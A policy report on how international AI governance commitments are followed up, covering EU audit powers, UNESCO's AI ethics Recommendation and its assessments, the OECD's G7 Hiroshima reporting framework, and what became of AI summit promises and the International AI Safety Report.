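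The auditors could do this because Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to give them any document or information they need for an audit. They can also make checks on the premises of anyone who receives EU money. This access let them see the internal report of 2022 and build their own estimate of spending from grant records. EU financial rules require the Commission's replies to be published alongside the audit, so the Commission had to defend its rejections in public. The European Parliament also considers the auditors' special reports when it decides each year whether to approve the Commission's management of the budget.

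The auditors learned less where these powers did not apply. Seven national authorities did not answer the auditors' survey. Industry associations said that companies had met their investment targets under two research partnerships, but based this on an anonymised survey whose reliability the auditors could not establish. The auditors also could not make the Commission accept their recommendations. Their audit appeared more than five years after the first plan, too late to correct most of the work it covered.

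Outside groups can follow a plan more quickly. Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* page, for example, is part of a civil society observatory that monitors how EU institutions carry out the 2025 plan. But these groups have no comparable right to enter a funded company's premises or take grant data from the Commission's systems.

Most AI summits have no common budget to audit and no treaty that gives an auditor the right to see governments' files. A host can open its own records, but it can't require other governments or companies to do the same. National audit offices could fill part of this gap, since many have the right to see their own governments' files. They could check whether a ministry had funded and carried out what its leaders endorsed at a summit, but they would usually have no access to a private company's safety work.

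## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and its national reports

UNESCO asks member states to report on whether they are following its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but it has no right to inspect their files. It also offers each state an assessment of its readiness to govern AI. These checks are weaker than the EU's audit, but they could in principle cover almost every country.

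The 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO says they did so by acclamation. The experts who worked on the Recommendation drafted the text itself rather than a separate report for officials to answer, so readers can compare the experts' draft line by line with the text governments accepted.

### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

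The work began in 2019, when UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology made a preliminary study of AI's effects on education, science, culture and communication. That November, member states decided to create an international standard on AI ethics in the form of a recommendation. They asked UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, for a draft in time for their next General Conference in 2021.

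Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and took about six weeks to write UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). UNESCO and its partners consulted on it over the summer. The online consultation drew more than 800 responses, and roughly 1,000 people joined regional meetings and workshops. Together, these produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts finished their revision by early September, which left them little time to consider each comment.

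Governments received the result, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), later that month. Only 48 member states, about a quarter, sent written comments. UNESCO's staff added these to the text in January and February 2021. Delegates from 102 member states then negotiated it in two online sessions, in April and June.

The April session covered only a small part of the text, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded delegates to discuss only substantive amendments that mattered greatly to their countries. Before the June session they met informally for another 12 days and worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The informal meetings could not take decisions, but many of the same people attended the June session, where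 they approved most of the paragraphs as proposed.

The table compares some passages of the experts' draft with the text adopted by UNESCO (2021).

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How states apply it | By taking "appropriate steps" | By taking the same steps "on a voluntary basis" |
| Ethical principles | States and others "must" respect them | States and others "should" respect them |
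| Surveillance | No mention in the principle on proportionality | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" |
| Grave decisions | Humans have the final say on life and death | Humans also have the final say where the effects are hard to reverse |
| Accountability | Oversight, impact assessment and due diligence | The same, plus audits and protection for whistle-blowers |
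| Comparing countries | UNESCO could publish a "comparative index" | No index |
| Learning from other countries | Governments could "provide feedback on each other's initiatives" | Governments could share experiences |

The later draft tightened several limits on the use of AI but weakened the means of comparing governments. Governments seem to have been more willing to accept rules about AI systems than to let anyone rank their performance.

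Some changes weakened the experts' text and others strengthened it, sometimes within a single passage. The experts had written that people have "the right to be aware" when an algorithm is making a decision. Delegates agreed to keep the language of rights for privacy but remove it here, and the adopted wording is that people "should be fully informed". The same paragraph is also stronger than the experts' version in one respect, because people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and ask a designated member of staff to correct it. In the passage on human dignity, the experts had listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should be denied respect. The list governments agreed on omits both, although it ends with "any other grounds".

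Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought this was already obvious, but they accepted the phrase. Delegates then agreed not to weaken the passage on the role of businesses too much, partly because they had just made the whole text explicitly voluntary. They had earlier used similar reasoning to reject a request from Russia and Iran to mention domestic law in a paragraph on open data. The text's lack of legal force helped protect its wording, but it also gave governments less reason to act on it.

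Russia also objected to the section on monitoring. Its delegates argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, that such a long section was premature, and that countries should receive UNESCO's two assessments only "upon request". Many governments disagreed. A senior UNESCO official replied that UNESCO's mandate included developing practical tools and that it had done the same for earlier standards. Governments had already inserted the word "interested" before "Member States" in the paragraph on assessments, and they said this was a sufficient safeguard. UNESCO can therefore assess a country only if its government wants it to. The rapporteur did not record who opposed the index or the mutual feedback.

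### The reports that governments owe

Members may choose whether to apply the Recommendation, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to report how they have acted on it. When they adopted the text, Azoulay said that UNESCO would "ask them to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. This is an advantage over the UN Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, under which governments had nothing to report, because a ministry that receives a request from UNESCO has to find someone to answer it or decide not to reply.

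UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which members adopted at the same conference in November 2021, shows how the reporting process works and how many governments take part. Governments sent in reports, and UNESCO's staff combined them into a consolidated report for the Executive Board, which supervises the organisation between conferences, and then for the General Conference in autumn 2025. The staff planned to publish a fuller analysis in early 2026, more than four years after adoption. According to Current Awareness Portal's *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開* (2025), an item from a Japanese library news service, 77 countries reported. That is about 40 per cent of UNESCO's members.

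AI is a more prominent subject than open science and may attract more replies, but a response rate near 40 per cent would still make the findings hard to interpret. Governments with a new law or strategy to report are probably more likely to answer, so a consolidated report will tend to overstate how much governments are doing. The EU's auditors had a milder version of this problem with their survey, but they could also consult the Commission's own records. UNESCO's staff have much less other evidence to use when a government does not reply, and they cannot force it to.

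UNESCO also had no central system for tracking decisions, which weakened accountability, according to *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (Goitsemang, 2026). The review was an inspection for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN organisations are run.

### The two assessments

The other part of the follow-up consists of two tools that UNESCO promised in the Recommendation, one for assessing countries and one for AI systems.

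The 27-page *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is UNESCO's tool for assessing countries. A government must first express interest. Researchers then examine the country's position in the areas the Recommendation lists: science, technology, the economy, education, law, regulation, infrastructure, society and culture. They ask, for example, whether the country has a data protection law, whether its universities teach AI and whether people outside the cities have a usable internet connection.

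Outside experts do much of the work on readiness assessments. In Uzbekistan, international and national experts carried out the research together. UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders network advises governments on demand, using both assessments as its main tools, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). The experts' involvement makes a readiness assessment more independent than a periodic report, though they still depend on the government's cooperation.

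The assessment should end with recommendations. UNESCO said in its 2021 announcement, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics*, that the tool would "recommend appropriate measures" for putting the ethics into practice. Each country report is therefore a small expert report of its own, and the problem of follow-through recurs at national level, where the government has to decide what to do with it. A report also goes out of date, since the Recommendation treats readiness as a "dynamic status" that countries may need to measure more than once.

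The Ethical Impact Assessment applies to a particular AI system. If a city wanted to use AI to decide who receives housing benefit, its officials would first identify the likely benefits and risks, including effects on human rights, workers and the environment. They would pay particular attention to vulnerable people, give citizens a say, and decide how to prevent, reduce and monitor any harm. If the system could threaten human rights, its developers should test it broadly, in real-world conditions if necessary. UNESCO supplies the method and training materials, but governments and companies have to carry out the assessments.

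UNESCO's figures for this activity are difficult to use. In its overview of 2024, UNESCO reported that it was helping 60 member states to bring the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. That is almost a third of its members, a wide reach for a voluntary programme. But this help is an output, and the figure does not show how many countries had finished a readiness assessment, published one or changed a law. The gap between these stages can be long. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out on 23 November 2025, four years to the day after the Recommendation's adoption.

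### Following one country: Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan's assessment had an unusually prominent launch at UNESCO's 2025 General Conference, held in the Uzbek city of Samarkand, where the UNESCO expert Marc-Antoine Dilhac presented the main findings. *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed*, an article on the event in the Uzbek newspaper Xalq so‘zi, reported that the country was continuing systematic reforms to adopt and develop AI on a large scale. It also mentioned a presidential decree on additional measures for developing AI.

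Uzbekistan has both an assessment and a decree, but the evidence supports only the conclusion that the assessment accompanied the reforms, not that it caused them. If Uzbekistan was "continuing" with the reforms when Dilhac spoke, at least some had begun earlier. The government was also hosting the conference, so it had a good reason to present its AI policy as a success.

A stronger case would need documents showing each step. The readiness report would have to recommend something missing from the government's earlier plans, such as creating an office to check the AI systems that ministries buy. A later decree would then have to create that office, and the next budget would have to fund it. Even then, officials might have wanted the office all along and asked the experts to recommend it. The report would still have been useful, since outside support can help a ministry persuade the finance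 ministry, but it would not have given the government a new idea.

Colombia raises a similar question. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Gabriel Ariza Cera, of Colombia's national commission for UNESCO, told an international meeting how the country had already built the Recommendation into its strategies and policies. This was Colombia's own account of its record, and it concerned the Recommendation, not a readiness assessment.

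Comparing countries that had an assessment with countries that did not would not solve the problem, because governments volunteer for assessments and those already planning an AI strategy are more likely to do so. These governments would probably pass more AI policies than others even if the assessments had no effect.

### Criticisms and UNESCO's answers

The most common criticism is that governments can ignore the Recommendation. Within days of its adoption, Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the members that had just declared themselves against mass surveillance were known to use AI for it. Azoulay answered that the text set "the first global normative framework" and left member states responsible for applying it, with UNESCO's support. This is a fair description of what UNESCO can do, but it doesn't help people whose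 government endorsed the principle and continued mass surveillance.

Critics also object that the tools measure readiness rather than conduct. A government could score well for its laws, universities and internet access and still use AI to track its opponents. An Ethical Impact Assessment might reveal the problem, but the government would have to assess its own surveillance system. The periodic reports could cover such conduct, though few governments are likely to volunteer it. UNESCO's reply to Russia in 2021 suggests why it designed the tools this way. The organisation defended them as practical help for interested governments, and a government is less likely to invite experts in if it expects them to publicise its abuses.

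UNESCO has been bolder with companies. It and the Thomson Reuters Foundation run an AI Company Data Initiative, which helps companies assess their practices against the Recommendation and gives investors more comparable information about them. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* summarised some of the results: 31 per cent of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12 per cent offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. A similar comparison of governments' claims with their practices would be valuable, and the experts' "comparative index" might have been a step towards it.

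Funding is a further weakness. Even the negotiation of the Recommendation relied on donors. The Netherlands and Kuwait helped pay for the April session, a Saudi foundation supported the Arabic interpretation, and Japan helped pay for the June session. Assessments in dozens of countries need a steadier source of funding. If UNESCO has to find a donor for each one, the donors' interests may affect which countries receive help and whether anyone follows up on the recommendations.

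### The American withdrawal

The United States did not take part in adopting the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO in 2018, and its officials attended the 2021 negotiation as observers. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later gave notice that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to the Japanese education ministry's briefing *ユネスコ（UNESCO）の動向と我が国の協力について* (MEXT, 2025).

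Once the US government leaves UNESCO, it will no longer have to report to the organization on how it applies the Recommendation. Because many of the leading AI companies are American, future consolidated reports will have a large gap. The main loss is information, since UNESCO could never have made the United States comply. Other members can still apply the Recommendation to American products in their own countries. The adopted text covers AI companies within a state's "effective territory and control" and recommends transparency for systems whose effects cross borders.

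UNESCO will also lose American dues. Its budget for 2024 and 2025, including voluntary contributions, was about $1.8 billion at the ministry's exchange rate, which had to cover all its work on schools, science, heritage and culture as well as AI. With less money from members, UNESCO will probably have to rely more on donors to pay for readiness assessments.

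## The G7 Hiroshima Process and company self-reporting

In 2023 the G7 took about five months to produce a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, compared with the two years UNESCO took to agree on a text. UNESCO now asks governments to report on its text, while companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow the G7 code since February 2025. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had reported on the code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group.

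### From a summit request to a code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. They told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. The OECD surveyed the G7 governments and published a stocktaking report on generative AI that September. It was unusual for an expert report because much of it summarised the views of the governments that would write the response. Officials' concerns included disinformation and copyright infringement. The G7's code of conduct addresses both, but these concerns were widespread in 2023 and could have come from elsewhere.

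On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a set of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers, such as looking for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on their systems, and securing them against attack.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Request for an international framework | G7 leaders, with Japan in the chair |
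| September 2023 | Stocktaking report on generative AI | OECD |
| October 2023 | Guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders |
| March 2024 | Request for ways to monitor the code | G7 ministers, with Italy in the chair |
| July to September 2024 | Pilot with 20 organisations in 10 countries | OECD |
| February 2025 | Reporting framework opened | OECD |
| April 2025 | First 19 reports published | OECD |
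| May 2026 | Version 2.0 of the framework | OECD, with France in the chair |

The G7 could move this fast partly because so few governments had to agree. Japan needed the consent of six other countries and the EU, while UNESCO's drafters had to satisfy 193 states. Japan also had to finish the text before its presidency ended in December if it wanted credit for it. The G7 has no secretariat, but it could use the OECD's staff, who had worked on AI for years and already had a set of AI principles that every G7 government supported.

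It also helped that the governments were writing rules for companies. The code requires almost nothing of ministries, so officials did not have to find money or change laws, and they had much less to lose than UNESCO's delegates. These conditions all applied at once, along with public alarm about ChatGPT, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

Monitoring took longer to set up. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers called for "appropriate tools and mechanisms" to monitor how organisations applied the code. A G7 working group then passed the task to the OECD, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). That October, ministers reviewed the pilot's results and promised to advance the reporting framework by the end of the year. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the leaders had issued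 the code.

The OECD says in its *G7 reporting framework* that "leading AI developers" informed the design. Academics and civil society groups also commented. Involving the companies probably made them more willing to take part, but it also gave them a say in how much scrutiny their work would get.

### How three companies answered one question

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* turns the code into 39 questions in seven sections. Each section lists which of the code's eleven actions its questions cover. Companies can write as much or as little as they like.

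The code's seventh action concerns ways to help people recognise AI-generated content. One method is a watermark, a signal in an image, recording or text that software or a viewer can detect. The OECD asks in question 5b whether an organisation uses such methods, how, and whether it follows international standards.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly full answer. It says the company attaches signed information about origin to images and videos from three of its products, puts visible watermarks on videos from Sora, its video generator, and marks audio from its custom voice tool with "invisible signals that are hard to remove". Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes SynthID, the company's watermark for images, audio, text and video, and concedes that such solutions were "still nascent and case-specific".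 Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence: "Please see the 'Transparency of AI Generation' section of our Transparency Hub."

Readers can compare some of these answers. OpenAI and Google both sit on the steering committee of a standards group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both name products that they mark, but only Google's answer covers text. Readers have to notice this gap by comparing the two, because the OECD did not ask companies to list what they leave unmarked.

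Neither company said what share of its output carries a mark, how often a mark survives cropping or editing, or how often a detector makes mistakes, so readers learn which methods the companies use but not how well they work. Readers have to follow a link out of the report to compare Anthropic's answer with the others. The company can change the linked page at any time, which makes it hard to see what has changed from one year to the next. However, linking spares a company from rewriting the same material for every framework it joins. Anthropic also answered the neighbouring question directly, describing how it reminds users that they are dealing with an AI assistant.

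Another of OpenAI's answers suggests that nobody at the OECD queries what companies submit. Question 6c is about taking part in research on AI safety and on tools for evaluating risk, but OpenAI referred readers to its answer to 5b, on watermarks. This was probably a slip, since the company described its safety research at some length in 6a, but an editor would have caught it.

The questionnaire's only safeguard for accuracy is a closing statement in which the submitter confirms that the information is "accurate and truthful" to the best of their knowledge. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD lists participants on its website under the Hiroshima brand but emphasises that this is not an endorsement or certification. The listing is the same whether a company submits a page of links or 60 pages of detail.

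### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations in the first round, which ranged from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School. After receiving one more report, the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also includes the analysis's main findings.

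Many organisations said they used red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some used AI tools to help. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards, an idea also found in the safety frameworks companies promised at Seoul. According to the early reading in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, while smaller organisations concentrated on their own sectors.

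Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Practices on training data were inconsistent. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but mainly the larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools.

These findings are a useful catalogue of methods, but they come from companies that volunteered to take part and chose what to say about themselves. The OECD (2025) announced the analysis under a headline about "growing transparency efforts", but a single round of reports can't show growth. A second round might, if the same companies answered the same questions.

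A more critical study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. The G7 members France, Italy and the United Kingdom had none. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

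The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and often covered different things. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it in their own products and services. Some of this variety was unavoidable, because a telecoms operator and a model developer have different things to report, but it means two answers to the same question may describe different activities.

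Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny had the staff to answer in detail, but relied heavily on their published policies and remained vague about how these worked in practice. The answers were vague partly because the OECD often asked whether an organisation did something without asking exactly what it did. A company could therefore answer a question on privacy by saying that it had a privacy policy.

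### Who did not report, and the 2026 update

When the framework opened, Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* listed 13 companies that had committed to taking part. All except Amazon were among the first 19 to report, a good record for a voluntary promise with a ten-week deadline.

Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI were also missing from the first round. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could not have joined, because an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that had adopted the OECD's AI principles. The reports therefore don't cover some of the most widely used AI models. Unlike UNESCO, the OECD has no fixed list of organisations that should report, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

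Few new reports followed the first publication. Five appeared by late November 2025, and only one more by May 2026.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It now has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so a company no longer has to work out which parts apply to it. The format is simpler and more structured, partly to attract small firms. The questions also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The changes the OECD announced respond to many of the complaints about comparability, but none of them adds an outside check on the answers.

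More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2026). They included Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, which was pledging for the second time. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though they could still report later, and Anthropic had already filed a report under the old version. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to report by 1 September.

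The pledges would roughly double participation if everyone kept them. But many of the firms that made them are small, and their reports would reveal little about how the developers of the most powerful models manage severe risks. The number of reports can rise quickly even if the most important companies don't submit one.

### Does self-reporting hold companies to account?

Supporters argue that self-reporting is worthwhile even if nobody checks the reports. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Firms can also borrow methods from one another's reports, and a business can read a supplier's report before signing a contract. In an article on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce,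 which reported in the first round, presents common reporting as a way to make AI governance less fragmented. Another article on the site, *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, makes the bolder claim that standard reporting creates "a baseline of accountability".

The internal benefits are plausible, although the evidence for them comes from organisations that chose to take part. But accountability requires that someone can discover when an answer is false or inadequate, and that the company then faces some consequence. The OECD cannot demand the documents behind an answer, and a company that gives a poor answer, or none, faces no consequence under the framework. At most, journalists, customers or regulators can hold a published answer against a company if its conduct later differs.

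CAIDP welcomed the first reports as "a meaningful step" but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity needed to protect their rights. It urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at the Canadian AI company Cohere, also questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, MLex reported from Paris in February 2025. But she saw value in "standardizing some of the questions to ask".

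The sharpest disagreement is over whether to rank companies' reports. Outside researchers already score G7 governments on their summit promises, and publishing a score for each company's report would at least embarrass the companies with the weakest ones. Participants strongly object, and told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. Bogen and colleagues write that University of Tokyo researchers who proposed a scoring system heard similar objections in their interviews.

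The companies have a point, since a firm that reports a failed test could score worse than one that leaves it out. But companies have not been very candid without ranking either, and their reports contain few test results. The lack of ranking also weakens the claim that the framework makes firms comparable, because customers who are supposed to use the reports to choose between suppliers will have to rank them somehow. And a company with strong practices has little reason to write a detailed report if readers can't tell it apart from a weaker competitor.

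Spot checks might be easier for companies to accept. The OECD could select a few answers each year and ask an outside expert to examine the evidence for them, much as the EU's auditors examined a sample of funded projects. This would test whether the answers were true, without grading the companies. The checks would cost money, and companies would have to agree to them because the framework is voluntary.

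### Dependence on each year's chair

The process has also depended on each G7 presidency's interest in it. Japan started it, and Italy made carrying out the code one of its priorities. Under Canada in 2025, it played a supporting role as the basis for the trust-building part of a roadmap on AI adoption. In December 2025, ministers meeting in Montréal asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

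France hosted the launch of version 2.0 alongside a ministerial meeting. Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. One declaration concerned protecting children online, and the other discussions of AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. France had invited executives from several AI companies, including Meta, to a working lunch, where the leaders could have asked why some of those companies had not reported.

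The promoters of the process also seem to influence which companies join. Japanese organisations were the largest group in the first round, and no French organisations reported. The pledges announced in Paris came from many French organisations, including the consultancy Capgemini, the advertising company Criteo and the Paris metro operator RATP. Governments presumably find it easiest to recruit companies they already deal with, so participation may shift with the G7 presidency.

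The OECD continued to take reports despite the leaders' silence, and has since begun a series on what version 2.0 submissions contain, first with *Inside AI risk management* and then *Governing agentic AI*. Japan also runs a Friends Group of governments that support the process, which had 66 countries and regions by March 2026 and announced its own action plan that month. Because the OECD provides a permanent secretariat and Japan, which founded the process, remains committed to it, the process can probably survive a year in which the leaders ignore it.

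Company reporting is harder to expand without the support of G7 governments. The OECD can improve the questionnaire, but it has little influence over a large developer that does not want to answer, and it would need governments' backing to start checking the answers. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and is not obliged to put company reporting back on the leaders' agenda.

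## The International AI Safety Report and governments' summit declarations

The AI summits change hosts each time, as the G7 changes its chair, but no body like the OECD follows up on their promises between meetings. Their most lasting product has been an expert report. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a scientific review of advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments also made promises at Bletchley and at the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They kept several of these, sometimes under a new name, but dropped the one that would have constrained AI companies most.

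### How the International AI Safety Report works

Accounts of who asked for the Report differ slightly. The UK government says it commissioned the Report, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says the nations at Bletchley mandated the series. In practice, the other governments backed the work politically and Britain provided the staff. According to IISD, a research institute that follows sustainable development policy, the secretariat sits inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

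An Expert Advisory Panel links the Report to governments. The 30 nations invited to Bletchley could each nominate a member, as could the UN, the OECD and the EU. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated in July 2025, lists nominees with quite different backgrounds. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, while Brazil and Chile nominated academics. Australia had not yet nominated anyone, but Liming Zhu of its national science agency later took the seat.

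The panel has no power to approve or block the text. Bengio (2026) notes that its members gave "technical feedback only", and the independent experts who wrote the Report had full discretion over its content. Governments therefore have less control over the Report than over the UN-backed climate assessments. This helps Bengio publish it about once a year but also makes its findings easier to ignore.

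Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, but their listed tasks do not include finding out what their governments do in response.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises under three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how people can manage them. The Report assesses evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, though its findings can read like advice. IISD, for example, told its readers that the Report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk, and listed evaluations of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting among the practices it highlights. The Report finds that several safeguards work better than one but does not advise governments to require them, so there are no recommendations to check governments against.

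The Report's timing also limits its effect on the summits it is meant to inform.

| Edition | Published | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 |

Diplomats usually start negotiating a summit text well before leaders arrive, so they had probably settled most of the wording by the time each edition came out. Some delegations may have seen drafts through their panel members. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, which would have reached the drafters of the New Delhi text sooner.

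Political support for the Report has slipped a little. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second, for which 29 nations nominated panel members. China stayed on the panel. The rule against recommending policy presumably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay involved, but it did not keep the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

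### Who endorsed each declaration

The number of governments endorsing a summit's main text fell at Seoul and then grew quickly.

| Summit and text | Endorsers | Position of the largest AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | United States and China both endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | United States endorsed, China did not |
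| Seoul statement by ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States endorsed, China did not |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China endorsed, United States did not |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 countries by March 2026 | United States and China both endorsed |

The United Kingdom also refused to sign at Paris, only 15 months after founding the summit series. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the government's reasons as a lack of practical clarity on global governance and concerns about national safety. RUSI suggests Britain may have been defending what it had started at Bletchley against a weaker text. That is possible, since Britain continued to fund its institute and the Report. Ministers may also, or instead, have preferred not to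 endorse a text that Washington had rejected.

The American government's reasons are less clear, because it issued no detailed objection to the text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and he criticised the earlier focus on safety. The Paris text imposed no regulation, so he was presumably objecting to the direction of the talks, or to wording about inclusion and sustainability that his administration disliked at home.

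A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The sequence is consistent with governments signing more readily when a text asks less of them, but India also invited far more countries than Britain had, so the number of signatories partly reflects the number of invitations. Whether anyone could later show that a signatory had broken a text is a better sign of what it demanded than how many countries signed it.

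### What became of five promises

Five of the promises are specific enough to follow.

| Promise | Made at | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley | Done, and continued beyond the first edition |
| National AI safety institutes | Bletchley | Done, then renamed and narrowed in Britain and the United States |
| An international network of institutes | Seoul | Launched in November 2024, renamed in December 2025 |
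| Proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk | Seoul | Dropped from the summits' texts |
| A set of charters, platforms and guides | New Delhi | Documents published, use voluntary |

Britain and the United States announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

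Both bodies still do much of the work governments set them up to do. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American centre announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, having made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The centre's place in government is less secure. An executive order of June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme that lets developers give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The President put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the scheme and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would be connected to the centre's testing or run separately.

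The institutes' network has had a similar history. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared at Seoul that they wanted their institutes to cooperate, and the American government hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco six months later. Members have since run joint tests of AI models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from the title, though Canada's institute still has "safety" in its own name. Members delivered the promised network, but it is hard to say what difference it has made. Some of the firmest cooperation has been between pairs of countries. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks of advanced AI, look into staff exchanges and coordinate some evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security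 partnership* (2026).

Governments made the least progress on their promise about risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of danger that governments or companies agree in advance to treat as unacceptable without further safeguards, such as a model giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. At Seoul, ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds and wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. In November 2024 the institutes agreed a short joint statement on how to assess risks, but it set no limits. Neither the Paris statement nor India's list of deliverables a year later included thresholds. Companies had promised at Seoul to set thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so governments by default left the task to the firms they had meant to constrain.

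No government announced that it was abandoning the work, so it is hard to establish why the work stopped. Ministers had not assigned it to a named body, and France, the next host, had other priorities. The task was also difficult because evaluators had no agreed way to measure how much help a model gives a would-be attacker. Even an enthusiastic French government might not have had credible proposals ready within nine months.

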